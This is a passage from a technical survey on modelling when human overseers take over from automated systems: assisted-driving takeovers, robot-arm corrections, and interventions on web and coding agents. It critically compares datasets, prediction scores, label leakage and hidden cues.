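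Takeovers aren't completely unpredictable either. On the validation set, which has 160 takeovers, XGBoost with posture data scored 0.102 against a base rate of 0.039. This score may be a little too high because the researchers also used these drivers to choose the model's settings. Still, it suggests the record contains a weak signal that a model with more training data might use better.

Another difficulty is that BATON pools takeovers that happen for very different reasons. The mix is probably similar to that in ADAS-TO, a separate dataset collected with the same kind of device. About 60% of the 16,446 takeovers in ADAS-TO accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) cites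 a study that sorted 739 takeovers by Tesla and Cadillac drivers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive types.

When a driver takes over to turn, the missing information is often the destination. Like the supervisor's phone call in the warehouse, this hidden cue has little to do with whether the agent was doing anything wrong. Giving the model the planned route would help it predict these takeovers, but a better camera probably wouldn't. So the researchers may be right that information is missing even if there is no hidden confounding. A cost model trained on all these takeovers might treat every junction as a mistake.

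Scores also differ widely between types of takeover, which the overall scores don't show. In the detection task, with each takeover scored once, AUPRC was 0.72 when the driver took back only the steering and 0.05 when the driver took back both steering and speed. About 5% of the test takeovers had no detectable driver input, and the researchers attribute these to the system, so the driver may not have decided anything in these cases. The anticipation filter should keep all of them, which would make them about 11 of the 92 takeovers it keeps.

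Vehicle logs rarely record why the driver took over. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of people who use Tesla's driving automation, notes that most research on disengagements has relied on technical data instead of in-depth accounts from users. If drivers briefly explained each takeover aloud, analysts could test how predictable takeovers are for each reason separately.

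BATON has no outside view to the sides or rear, so a driver who takes over because of a motorcycle in the mirror may be reacting to something the models couldn't observe. The driver's state is better covered because the richer models received cabin video, but only as body positions twice a second or as the output of a general-purpose video encoder. A quick glance at a mirror could easily be lost in either form.

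The road video shows relevant cues before many dangerous takeovers. In *ADAS-TO*, an earlier analysis of that dataset, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model examine frames from 285 critical takeovers. The model found visual cues, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, at least three seconds before the takeover in 59.3% of them. But the prompt asked for early signs of a critical event, and the study had no clips without a takeover for comparison. Drivers often see brake lights and red lights without taking over, so the 59.3% figure doesn't measure how well such cues predict takeovers.

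Finally, overseer noise could produce a low score even with perfect sensors. Everybody in BATON drove their own car on their own route, so there is no second decision about the same situation to help separate a hidden cue from noise. The matched-pair test used on emergency doctors needs a record of how each case turned out. It would be easier to run a replay test like the one in the warehouse example, in which several people judge the same recordings, cut off a second before the driver's first input. If they often agreed with the driver, the models probably missed something in the recordings.

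### Takeovers while closing on another vehicle

Wang and Zhou selected takeovers by hand to narrow the range of reasons behind them. They first used rules to flag turns, lane changes and stops for traffic signals, and reviewers then checked the video and the car's signals. This left 6,206 takeovers in which the car kept to its lane or followed another vehicle. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets agreed 79.4% of the time, so people can't always identify the type of takeover even with the full recording.

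The study's prediction model covers a narrower situation, which the researchers call a closing episode. An episode begins when the car has been gaining on the vehicle ahead for about a second, and lasts up to three seconds. The main sample has 1,887 episodes, of which 308 ended with the automation switching off. It stayed on in the comparison episodes, which come from the same drives.

Every quarter of a second, the model estimates the chance that the automation will switch off in the next quarter-second. Its inputs are the car's speed, how quickly it is gaining on the vehicle ahead and how urgent the approach is. The agent's observations are therefore the logged state of the car and its immediate past, without video.

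The measure of urgency is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 5/50 = 0.10 per second. If the closing speed stayed constant, the car would hit the one ahead in ten seconds, the inverse of the looming value.

Excess looming measures how much more urgent the approach has become than it would be if a typical person had been driving for the last second. A simple braking formula, fitted to 822 cases in which drivers kept following the same vehicle after a takeover, estimates what a typical person would do. The simulation starts from the car's actual state one second ago and has the vehicle ahead move as it really did. The simulated looming is then compared with the real value.

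If the automation in the example above doesn't brake, a second later the gap is 45 metres and looming has risen to 0.111. If a person had been driving and had braked gently, so that the car was gaining at 4.5 metres per second, the gap would be 45.25 metres and looming would be 0.099. The excess is the difference, about 0.012. In the real episodes, each additional 0.01 of excess looming went with about 20% higher odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter-second, after adjustment for the other inputs.

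Adding excess looming to the model raised its AUROC on drivers it had not trained on from 0.756 to 0.765, a small gain of 0.009 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.017).

The finding fits the idea that people take over when the automation brakes later than they would. Excess looming can be calculated entirely from the log, so the finding isn't evidence of a hidden cue. A more flexible model based on decision trees performed about as well without excess looming when given one second of motion history. Excess looming mainly helps a simple model make better use of the recent past.

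### Traces of the driver's action

As in BATON, the car's motion could reveal that the driver has already acted. Wang and Zhou leave pedal and steering inputs out of the model, and their main sample excludes episodes with any driver input in the three seconds before the car starts closing. But the driver may still act during the episode. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. The comparison episodes come from stretches with no driver input, so any effect of a pedal on the car's motion would identify the episode as a takeover.

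The driver's actions before the switch-off probably have little effect on excess looming. The median time between the first braking or steering action and the switch-off was 0.08 seconds, which gives the car little time to respond. Braking also reduces looming, so it would tend to weaken the association instead of creating it. Accelerating would tend to strengthen the association, but the accelerator came first in only 15 of the 308 cases. Predicting the first pedal press instead of the switch-off changed the odds ratio only from 1.203 to 1.200.

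That check concerns the odds ratio, not the AUROC. A model could still raise its AUROC by using a sudden drop in closing speed as a sign that the driver is braking. However, some of the successful predictions came early. With an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 5.3% of the comparison episodes, the model caught 48% of the switch-offs, and 29% at least a second in advance. A stricter check would apply BATON's rule and end the input one second before the driver's first action.

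Part of the AUROC may also reflect how the researchers selected the episodes. They used different rules to choose where takeover and comparison episodes began, and the median starting speed was 17.2 metres per second for takeovers and 22.5 for comparisons. Speed is one of the model's inputs, so this difference could help the model tell the two apart.

### Why the two studies' scores differ

An AUROC of 0.765 may seem far better than an AUPRC of 0.056, but the two numbers answer different questions.

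| | BATON, anticipation | ADAS-TO, closing episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers included | Any reason | While closing on a tracked vehicle |
| Number of takeovers scored | 92 | 308 |
| Prediction covers | The next 3 s | The next 0.25 s |
| Driver's action | At least 1 s after the input ends | May already have begun |
| Score | AUPRC 0.056 | AUROC 0.765 |
| Score of an uninformative model | 0.035 | 0.5 |

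How predictable takeovers appear depends heavily on the measure. In the first version of BATON, a neural network given only the road video had an AUROC of 0.749 for takeovers and an AUPRC of 0.268. The AUROC is close to Wang and Zhou's, but at many thresholds most of the windows such a model flagged would be false alarms. A warning system would have the same problem in Wang and Zhou's data, where the automation switched off in only 1.8% of the quarter-seconds.

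The selection of takeovers also affects how hard they are to predict. The car can measure that a driver is getting too close to a lorry, but it may have no sign that a driver wants to turn left until the last moment. The time window in ADAS-TO makes the task easier still, because a situation a quarter of a second from a takeover usually looks more urgent than one two or three seconds away. Researchers would need to run one model on the same takeovers with both sets of rules to find out how much each difference contributes.

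### Absent from the state or absent from the sensors

Wang and Zhou also compared the video with the log for 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them (13%), the video showed a vehicle in the car's path that was missing from the logged state, appeared in it late or didn't match it.

An intervention model that used only the logged state would predict these takeovers poorly. The vehicle ahead also affects the risk of a collision, so the model's residuals would be related to danger. If the agent's policy receives only this state, the vehicle is a hidden cue and its effect is hidden confounding. The vehicle isn't hidden from a policy that receives the video, although the policy might still fail to recognise it. The shout in the warehouse is different because neither the state nor the camera images contain any trace of it.

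If the cue is absent from the state but present in the sensor record, an engineer could solve the problem with better tracking software or a policy that uses the video. A new sensor is necessary only if the raw record lacks the cue too. One way to check is to train one model to predict interventions from the state and another to predict them from the state plus the video. If the second model is clearly more accurate, the video contains something the state lacks. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, as BATON's attempts to add video features illustrate.

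The 97 cases don't prove that the automation missed the vehicles. About two-thirds of the clips in ADAS-TO come from cars under the control of the manufacturer's own system, and the log doesn't include which vehicle that system chose to follow. The system may have tracked the vehicle correctly when the logged tracking was wrong. The reviewers also looked only at safety-critical takeovers, so nobody knows how often the same discrepancies occur when drivers leave the automation on.

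The closing-episode model could not have revealed the problem. It needs a reliable record of the vehicle ahead to calculate looming, so the researchers excluded 218 candidate takeovers that lacked one. Its AUROC of 0.765 therefore applies to situations in which the logged state was mostly complete.

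## People correcting robot arms

People who supervise a robot arm while it learns a task can usually take over with a handheld controller when an attempt goes wrong. Models of these takeovers often make a Markov assumption, which means that the person's reaction depends only on the current state and what the robot is doing in it, not on what happened earlier. If people also respond to the past, a model that receives only the present will have large residuals, even if the robot's sensors recorded everything the person saw. Here, the agent's observations are the current state, and an analyst wants to know how much recent history would improve the predictions.

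### A rule based on the current state

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, derive such a rule from the probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no choices. They give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass. They have to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the rule compares what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do:

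P(intervention | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c), with a′ drawn from π̂

Here, s is the current state, a is the action the person would take, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning how well the task should go afterwards. The expectation E averages the value of the robot's possible actions a′ over π̂, the person's mental model of the robot. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If a person thinks their action has a value 2 higher than the robot's and c is 1, they intervene with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. If they expect the robot to do as well as they would, the probability is Φ(−1) = 0.16.

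In a study, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a hole in a box, and they intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their rule leaves out how people judge a situation over time, for example by waiting to see whether they can still fix a failure. Even in this test, their networks used more than a single moment, since they received the three previous timesteps along with the current one.

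### Progress over several steps

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared the Markov assumption with records of real people. Eight participants with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning. This produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants watched one view of the whole workspace and another of the gripper.

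The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and V*(s), the value of state s. The robot is rewarded only for completing the task, so V* roughly measures how close it is to the goal. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a state d steps from success has a value of about 0.99^d, which is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.67 at 40.

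The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best action was nearly the same in states where people intervened and states where they did not. If people were reacting to bad actions, it should have been lower where they intervened. Progress over the last k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), was lower before interventions for every participant and on every task.

Some of this contrast may come from how the two quantities are measured. An action that sets the robot back by two steps lowers the value by only 2%, and errors in a learned value function could easily hide that. Nine such actions in a row would lower it by about 17%. So if bad actions tend to come in runs, progress would predict interventions better even if people reacted only to the latest action.

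The researchers turned their finding into a simple rule:

P(intervention) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The rule measures progress over a horizon of k steps and counts it as stalled when it falls below a threshold δ. The probability of an intervention is α when progress has stalled and β when it hasn't. The researchers tried horizons from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose k = 9 and δ = −0.158 for all participants and tasks.

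They describe people as intervening when progress stalls, but the fitted rule mostly detects setbacks. A robot that stands still makes zero progress, which is above the threshold of −0.158. By the approximate formula for V*, a robot 50 steps from the goal would have to fall back to about 80 steps away within nine steps to reach the threshold, as it might if it dropped the object.

### Predictions on held-out data

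The appendix to *Q-OIL* compares the progress rule with a rule based on how poor the robot's current action is, and with random guesses made as often as people intervened. Recall is the share of interventions the rule flagged. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the last row are derived from the published figures.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rule | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 |
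| Current-action rule | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 |
| Random guesses | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.08 |
| Always "intervention" | 0.084 | 1 | 0.15 |

The precision of random guesses equals the base rate, so people intervened at about 8.4% of steps in this test. In 1,000 steps with 84 interventions, the progress rule would flag about 290 steps and catch 51 interventions, while flagging 290 steps at random would catch 24. Progress clearly helps predict when people intervene, but more than four out of five flags are false alarms. The current-action rule has only a slightly higher F1 than always predicting an intervention.

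The comparison may make the progress rule look better than it is, because the researchers chose k and δ to maximise F1 on data they also call held-out, and they describe no similar search for the current-action rule. With only two settings, overfitting is probably a minor problem. Participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the study partly measured how well they followed instructions, which is a bigger concern than overfitting.

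Which steps count as interventions also matters. The full dataset has about 40,000 steps under human control, or 20% of the total, compared with 8.4% in this test. If the test includes steps after a takeover has begun, the nine-step window contains some steps that the person controlled. This leakage could help the rule, because 30% of the takeovers in the study moved the robot further from the goal.

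Finally, the result counts against only one rule based on the current state and action, and other such rules might do better. For example, the current state shows whether the object has fallen off the table, without any history. A flexible model trained on the full state might therefore catch many of the same interventions as the progress rule.

### Agreement on six algorithms

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether simulated overseers that follow the progress rule lead to the same conclusions as human ones. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, in 48 runs total. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with simulated overseers.

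The ranking from the progress rule matched the human ranking exactly, for a Spearman correlation of 1.0. This measure depends only on ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours would lower ρ to 0.94.

A random ordering of the six algorithms would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. But a simulated overseer could do much better than a random ordering without realistic timing, because some algorithms handle poor corrections far better than others, and any reasonable simulation might show this. Two of the six algorithms are versions of *Q-OIL*. Another two, HIL and RLIF, failed to learn within the time allowed when real people supervised them, so the order of those two means little. Each human ranking is based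 on only eight runs per algorithm.

More importantly, the correlation is about which algorithm learns best and doesn't test when individual interventions happen. In the simulations, α was 0.599 and β was 0.377. An overseer who applied these probabilities at every step would intervene at at least 38% of steps, several times the 8.4% in the prediction test. A simulation can evidently rank algorithms correctly without matching how often people intervene.

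### Value and expectation

Calculating progress as *Q-OIL* does requires a policy that can already do the task, and a robot with such a policy would need few corrections. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues instead estimated value from the robot's own attempts. Their system, also called UniIntervene, takes over when the robot's estimated progress stalls. They labelled each successful attempt with a value that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and each failed attempt with 0 throughout. On held-out insertion attempts, the model's average estimate was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures.

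Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) point out in *ValueFormer* that a failed attempt often goes well until a mistake, so labelling all of it 0 teaches the model to associate good early behaviour with failure. Their labels for failed attempts instead follow the curve for successful ones up to the stage where the mistake occurred, then decline.

Even an accurate value function may not match what the overseer regards as progress. In *Q-OIL*, people often chose actions with a lower estimated value than those of the policy the robot eventually learned. *Q-OIL* suggests that people were often solving the task in another way, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A robot approaching from the right might then look wrong to the person watching, even though V* is rising.

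The overseer's expectation of the robot, π̂, isn't recorded either, so Korkmaz and Bıyık estimate it with a second neural network, which they train together with the robot's policy. Under their formula, a person who sees a value gap of 2 and an effort cost of 1 is exactly as likely to intervene as one who sees a gap of 3 and a cost of 2, so the same behaviour can have different explanations. They set the effort cost, c, in advance, and if they set it too high, training can compensate by making π̂ too pessimistic about the robot.

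People's expectations depend partly on what they have already seen. Someone who has watched the arm drop a can twice may step in early on the third attempt, before anything has gone wrong. If the log includes the earlier attempts, the intervention model is only missing history that could be added to its input. If the person learned about the problem from a colleague, that knowledge is a hidden cue. It may also cause hidden confounding, because the arm's tendency to drop cans affects both whether the person steps in and whether the arm drops the next can.

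### Scores reported by other systems

Several robot systems from 2026 learn when to intervene, but few have scores that can be compared with those in *Q-OIL*. UniIntervene++, the successor to UniIntervene, uses a record of its recent choices and their results to choose between the robot's learned policy and two automatic forms of help. Lin and colleagues evaluate it by its success rate, which averaged 89.67% over five tasks, and by the share of steps under human control, which was 0.77%. Neither figure measures how well the system predicts a person's decisions, because it learns which of these options works best.

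The earlier UniIntervene does have a prediction score, an F1 of 0.882, which fell to 0.832 without the component that tracks value over time. This score is hard to compare with the progress rule's 0.27 because Deng and colleagues created the intervention labels by applying fixed rules to the system's own value estimates, marking declines, plateaus and sudden drops over eight steps. A model that tracks value over time should do well on such labels whether or not people would have intervened at those moments.

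*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports AUPRCs between 0.869 and 0.997 with one robot policy for predicting whether an unsupervised attempt fails. In the simulated experiments, a program stands in for the human expert. Unlike task failure, a human takeover depends partly on the overseer's patience and expectations.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, train a model on real takeovers. It estimates from the current state and action whether the operator will be in control at the next step, and the robot learns to avoid situations where this is likely. They evaluate the method by task success and by how much the operator has to intervene. A single operator followed a fixed rule, taking over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. This should make the takeovers easier to predict from the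 current state, because both conditions are usually visible at the time. Yin and colleagues warn that the model may need recalibrating for a more or less cautious operator.

The closest comparison is *ValueFormer*, which monitors two robot arms as they assemble sandwiches. Sa and colleagues collected 134 attempts with 333 takeovers and tested on 24 held-out attempts. A model trained only on manually marked mistakes had an AUROC of 0.69 and an average precision (a common way to calculate AUPRC) of 0.38. Training on takeovers as well raised these to 0.94 and 0.82.

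The model receives eight seconds of images and joint positions, because a single frame isn't enough to tell a mistake from the arms' normal repeated movements. This choice fits the idea that history matters, but the improvement from 0.38 to 0.82 came from extra labels, so it doesn't show how much the eight seconds helped.

Leakage may also contribute to the score. The training labels run from 1.5 seconds before a takeover to 3 seconds after it starts, so many positive frames show the person already in control. If the test labels work the same way, the average precision partly measures detection of takeovers that have already begun. But the model raised an alarm before 95% of takeovers, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds and a false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, so it was at least partly predicting them.

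### Refitting with longer histories

An analyst can check for missing history by training the same kind of intervention model on longer and longer windows and comparing the residuals on held-out attempts.

Suppose a camera shows a gripper just above a can. At 20% of such moments, the arm has been hovering without progress, and the overseer intervenes with probability 0.5. At the other 80%, it has only just arrived, and the probability is 0.1. If the current frame looks the same in both cases, a model that receives only that frame predicts an intervention with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Its residual variance is 0.1476, the same as for the warehouse overseers. A model that also receives the last nine frames can distinguish the two cases, which lowers the residual variance to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.122. The difference could easily be mistaken for the effect of a hidden cue,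 even though the camera recorded everything needed to distinguish the cases.

The analyst should score only moments when the robot has been in control for the whole window, and end the input before the takeover. Otherwise a longer window may just show that a person is already controlling the robot. The held-out data should include people who aren't in the training data, since a model can also use history to recognise an individual's habits.

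If the longer window helps, the analyst can try a single frame from about a second before the end of the original input. If that frame works as well as the longer window, the overseer may have reacted late. If the longer window works better, the model is probably using change over time, as the progress rule does.

A residual may fail to shrink for reasons other than a hidden cue, such as too little data to learn from long windows. This could be why a minute of context barely improved anticipation in the driving data. Before concluding that a sensor is missing, the analyst can add the results of the robot's previous attempts to the history. If this reduces the residual, the overseer was probably relying on memory of past failures, and engineers can give the agent that record without installing new sensors.

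## People stepping in on web and coding agents

Agents that browse the web or write code work entirely on a computer, so a log can include everything on the screen. Missing sensors are less of a problem than for vehicles on a road or robots in a warehouse. But the log's only record of the user is what they typed or clicked, and people also stop these agents for reasons they never state.

CowCorpus, the dataset behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, covers 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent's help. Ten standard tasks were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten freely. The agent proposed actions such as clicking a button, and the user could pause it or take over at any time. The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps across the 400 trajectories (records of single attempts at a task). The human total is doubtful because the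 paper also gives averages of 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task, which would make about 500 in all. The same calculation for agent steps gives 2,640, close to the reported total.

### Predicting the next intervention

At each step t, the model has to estimate

p(y_t = 1 | o_t, â_t, τ_{t−1})

Here y_t is 1 if the user intervenes, and â_t is the action the agent proposes. The observation o_t is a screenshot plus the page's accessibility tree, a text description of its buttons, links and other elements. The history τ_{t−1} contains all earlier observations and actions, including the user's. The agent's observations therefore cover this full history as well as the current page.

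The formula defines a probability, but the models in the study output only "ask the user" or "continue". AUPRC and AUROC can't be computed without a score to rank the steps by, so the results have to be compared with simple rules. The paper reports about one intervention for every seven other steps, and at that ratio a rule that always answers "continue" is right 87.5% of the time. The test set has slightly more interventions (37 of 251 steps), so the rule does slightly worse there.

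The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 training steps:

| | Always "continue" | Always "ask" | Gemma, base | Gemma, fine-tuned | LLaVA, base | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0.239 | 0.853 | 0.183 | 0.817 |
| Interventions: precision | 0 | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.471 |
| Interventions: recall | 0 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.216 |
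| Interventions: F1 | 0 | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.296 |
| Other steps: precision | 0.853 | 0 | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| Other steps: recall | 1 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.963 | 0.215 | 0.921 |
| Other steps: F1 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.918 | 0.343 | 0.897 |
| Perfect Timing Score | 0 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.303 | 0.017 | 0.201 |

The paper's abstract reports a 61.4–63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy. These are percentage-point gains in step accuracy, from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA. Both base models scored far below a baseline that always predicts "continue", and neither beat it after fine-tuning.

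Much of the improvement over the base models' low scores came from learning to answer in the right format and to say "continue" most of the time, which has little to do with understanding people. Base Gemma's answer was to ask the user at about 221 of the 251 steps. Base LLaVA predicted none of the 37 interventions, but its scores imply that it answered "continue" at only eight of them, so it must have given neither answer at the other 29.

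Fine-tuned Gemma predicted interventions better than chance. Eight of the 16 steps it flagged were interventions, whereas 16 random flags would catch two or three. But it missed the other 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, reached a higher F1 of 0.318 when the researchers gave it two examples and let it reason before answering.

The Perfect Timing Score is the study's own measure. For each intervention, it gives credit for a prediction at exactly the right step and deducts for false alarms before it:

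PTS = σ(hit − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here hit is 1 or 0, d is how many steps early each false alarm came, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A hit with no false alarms scores 1, and a hit with one false alarm two steps earlier scores 0.75. By this formula, a model that never predicts an intervention should score σ(0)/σ(1) = 0.68, but the paper reports 0, so the actual calculation must have included something else. Fine-tuned Gemma scored highest, at 0.303, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.293 without fine-tuning. With only 37 interventions, that difference is weak evidence that Gemma is better.

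### Differences between users

The researchers split the data by trajectory, so steps from one attempt never appear in both training and test data. But the ten standard tasks almost certainly appear in both, and so do the same people, because most of them contributed up to 20 trajectories. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would predict a new user's interventions. A similar overlap raised the scores in the driving data.

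The researchers also tested whether knowing what kind of user is watching helps predict interventions. For each person, they calculated how often the person intervened, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups. "Takeover" users step in rarely and late, and tend to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervene often and alternate with the agent. "Collaborative" users make short, early corrections and then hand back control. "Hands-off" users leave the agent alone.

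The researchers trained another version of LLaVA for each of the three groups other than the hands-off one, and tested every version on all three. For the hands-on and collaborative groups, the matching version had the best timing score. For takeover users, the hands-on version did better than the takeover version. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data, since the takeover group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps. If the test set contained a sixth of these interventions, as usual, the takeover result depends on about two of them.

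The group labels also leak some information about the interventions the model has to predict, because the clustering used each person's whole record, including the trajectories in the test set. A fairer test would assign people to groups using only their earlier tasks. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) takes a related approach to permission requests, predicting a person's decisions from their own earlier ones and those of people with similar histories.

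Knowing only how often each group intervenes wouldn't help much in predicting interventions. Takeover users intervened at 8.4% of steps and hands-on users at 12.5%, but this difference explains less than 0.5% of the variance in whether users in these two groups intervened at a given step. If style matters, it must be mostly because the groups react to different things or at different times.

The researchers left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict. But a deployed agent will have users who never intervene, and a model can raise false alarms for them. If the hands-off group had contributed another 100 test steps, and fine-tuned Gemma had flagged them as often as it flagged other steps without interventions, it would have raised about four more false alarms. Its precision would have dropped from 0.50 to about 0.41.

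In a follow-up study, 16 people used an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted an intervention. Its ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the original agent's. However, only four of the 16 had taken part in the first study, and the new agent interrupted people less. A comparison with an agent that asked equally often at random moments would be needed to show that the predictions themselves were useful.

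*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that users differ. In its survey, 203 developers rated how much autonomy they give coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could come from developers differing in which activities they trust agents with, or from noise. The survey can't separate the two because each developer rated each activity only once, just as the log of the constructed warehouse overseers couldn't separate hidden cues from noise.

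An individual's style also varies between sessions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the user's behaviour in each recorded coding session, for example as that of an expert who corrects details or someone who makes vague requests. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions were of that user's most common type. This overstates users' consistency, because 22% of the 589 users had only one session, which matches automatically. If the average gives every user equal weight, the average for the other users is about 67%.

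### Preferences the user never stated

People in the CowCorpus study often stepped in because the agent was doing something they didn't want. Sometimes the agent ignored a limit they had given it, such as shoes under $100. The reason for stepping in is then in the log, and a good enough model could find it. In other cases, people didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choose the wrong one. The screenshot shows the brand in the basket, but not that this user dislikes it.

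An unstated preference is a hidden cue that exists only in the user's mind. If the agent learns from whether the user is happy with the purchase, the preference affects both the intervention and the outcome, so it causes hidden confounding. A model trained on many users would learn to avoid unpopular brands, even for a user who likes one of them.

Such a cue is also harder to detect than the shout in the warehouse, because a second overseer doesn't share it. Suppose there are four brands of toothpaste, each the favourite of a quarter of users. A user intervenes with probability 0.1 if the agent picks their favourite and 0.9 if it picks another. Whichever brand the agent picks, the best prediction for an unknown user is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70, so the residual variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The user's preference accounts for 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8² = 0.12, or 57%, of that variance. But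 if two users chosen at random watch the same agent, their residuals won't correlate, because one user's favourite doesn't help predict the other's. An analyst who relied on this comparison would mistake the whole residual for noise.

Showing the same user the same choice on different days would reveal the preference, because the residuals would then correlate at 0.57. The analyst would need to compare several brands for each user, since a user who intervenes often regardless of brand would also look consistent. Users could also write down their preferences before the task, without showing the list to the agent, but this would miss any preference they discover only when they see the wrong product.

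CowCorpus doesn't include a count of interventions that came from unstated preferences. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* gives a partial answer for coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the instruction had left out something important. For example, one developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that scrolls endlessly. A larger share of episodes, 38%, involved a rule that the developer had stated explicitly, so the agent could have known about it.

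The 12% is only a rough guide to how common hidden preferences are, because the language model's labels for causes matched those of human experts 72% of the time. The study also excludes disagreements that never reached the chat, such as when a developer silently rewrites the agent's code, and the reasons for these may be the hardest to infer from the log.

### Labels assigned in hindsight

A model can score much higher when the interventions it predicts are not decisions made by people. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Intervene, a dataset of 6,923 moments just before a coding agent acts. Each moment is labelled ALLOW if the action should go ahead, REDIRECT if the agent should get advice and try again, or HARD-PAUSE if the agent needs information or permission from a person. A small language model with 1.7 billion parameters predicts these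 labels from the task, the history and the proposed action. Its F1 for interventions is 0.79, compared with 0.30 for fine-tuned Gemma on CowCorpus.

GPT-5.5 assigned most of the labels after seeing what happened next. It was told to judge whether an intervention would have made the agent more likely to complete the task. Human reviewers, who could also see what happened next, then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570. About two-thirds of the moments come from two collections of trajectories generated by coding agents. The rest come from SWE-chat, which does record real developers, but the labels don't show whether a developer stopped the agent.

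Of the 1,243 test cases, the closest to real behaviour are 121 HARD-PAUSE cases in which the agent asked a developer a question. Even in these, the agent decided when to stop, and the researchers kept a case only if the answer was necessary for progress. The developer's reply may well contain private information, but the researchers removed both the question and the reply from the model's input. The other cases include the agent's proposed action, so a missing action might be enough to identify these cases, unless something replaced the deleted question. This could partly explain the model's high F1 of 0.93 for HARD-PAUSE.

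Zhao and colleagues write the label as y = A(x, e), where x is what the agent knew before acting and e is mainly what happened afterwards. The formula has no term for what a developer knew at the time. Any errors the model makes may come from not having e or from inconsistent labelling, but they can't be evidence that an overseer acted on a hidden cue, because no overseer made the decision.

Suppose a developer stops an agent from installing a library because their company has banned it, and the ban isn't written anywhere in the project. If another agent installs the same library in a recorded trajectory and all the tests pass, the label will probably be ALLOW. A model that predicts ALLOW would then match the label but fail to predict that the developer would intervene. Conversely, an edit that nobody would have questioned can get the label REDIRECT because it causes a failure ten steps later.

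In the SWE-chat cases, what happened next may include a complaint from the developer, so some private information could indirectly affect the labels. But each label would still be GPT-5.5's opinion of the action, so predicting it well wouldn't show that the developer's decision was predictable.

Hindsight labels can still be better for improving an agent. With the small model monitoring it, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 test problems instead of 15. People sometimes step in unnecessarily and fail to step in when they should, and a model that copied their decisions would copy these mistakes too.

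### Interruptions and approvals in real coding sessions

SWE-chat itself is a better source of observed interventions. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents recorded. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message). They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code didn't work.

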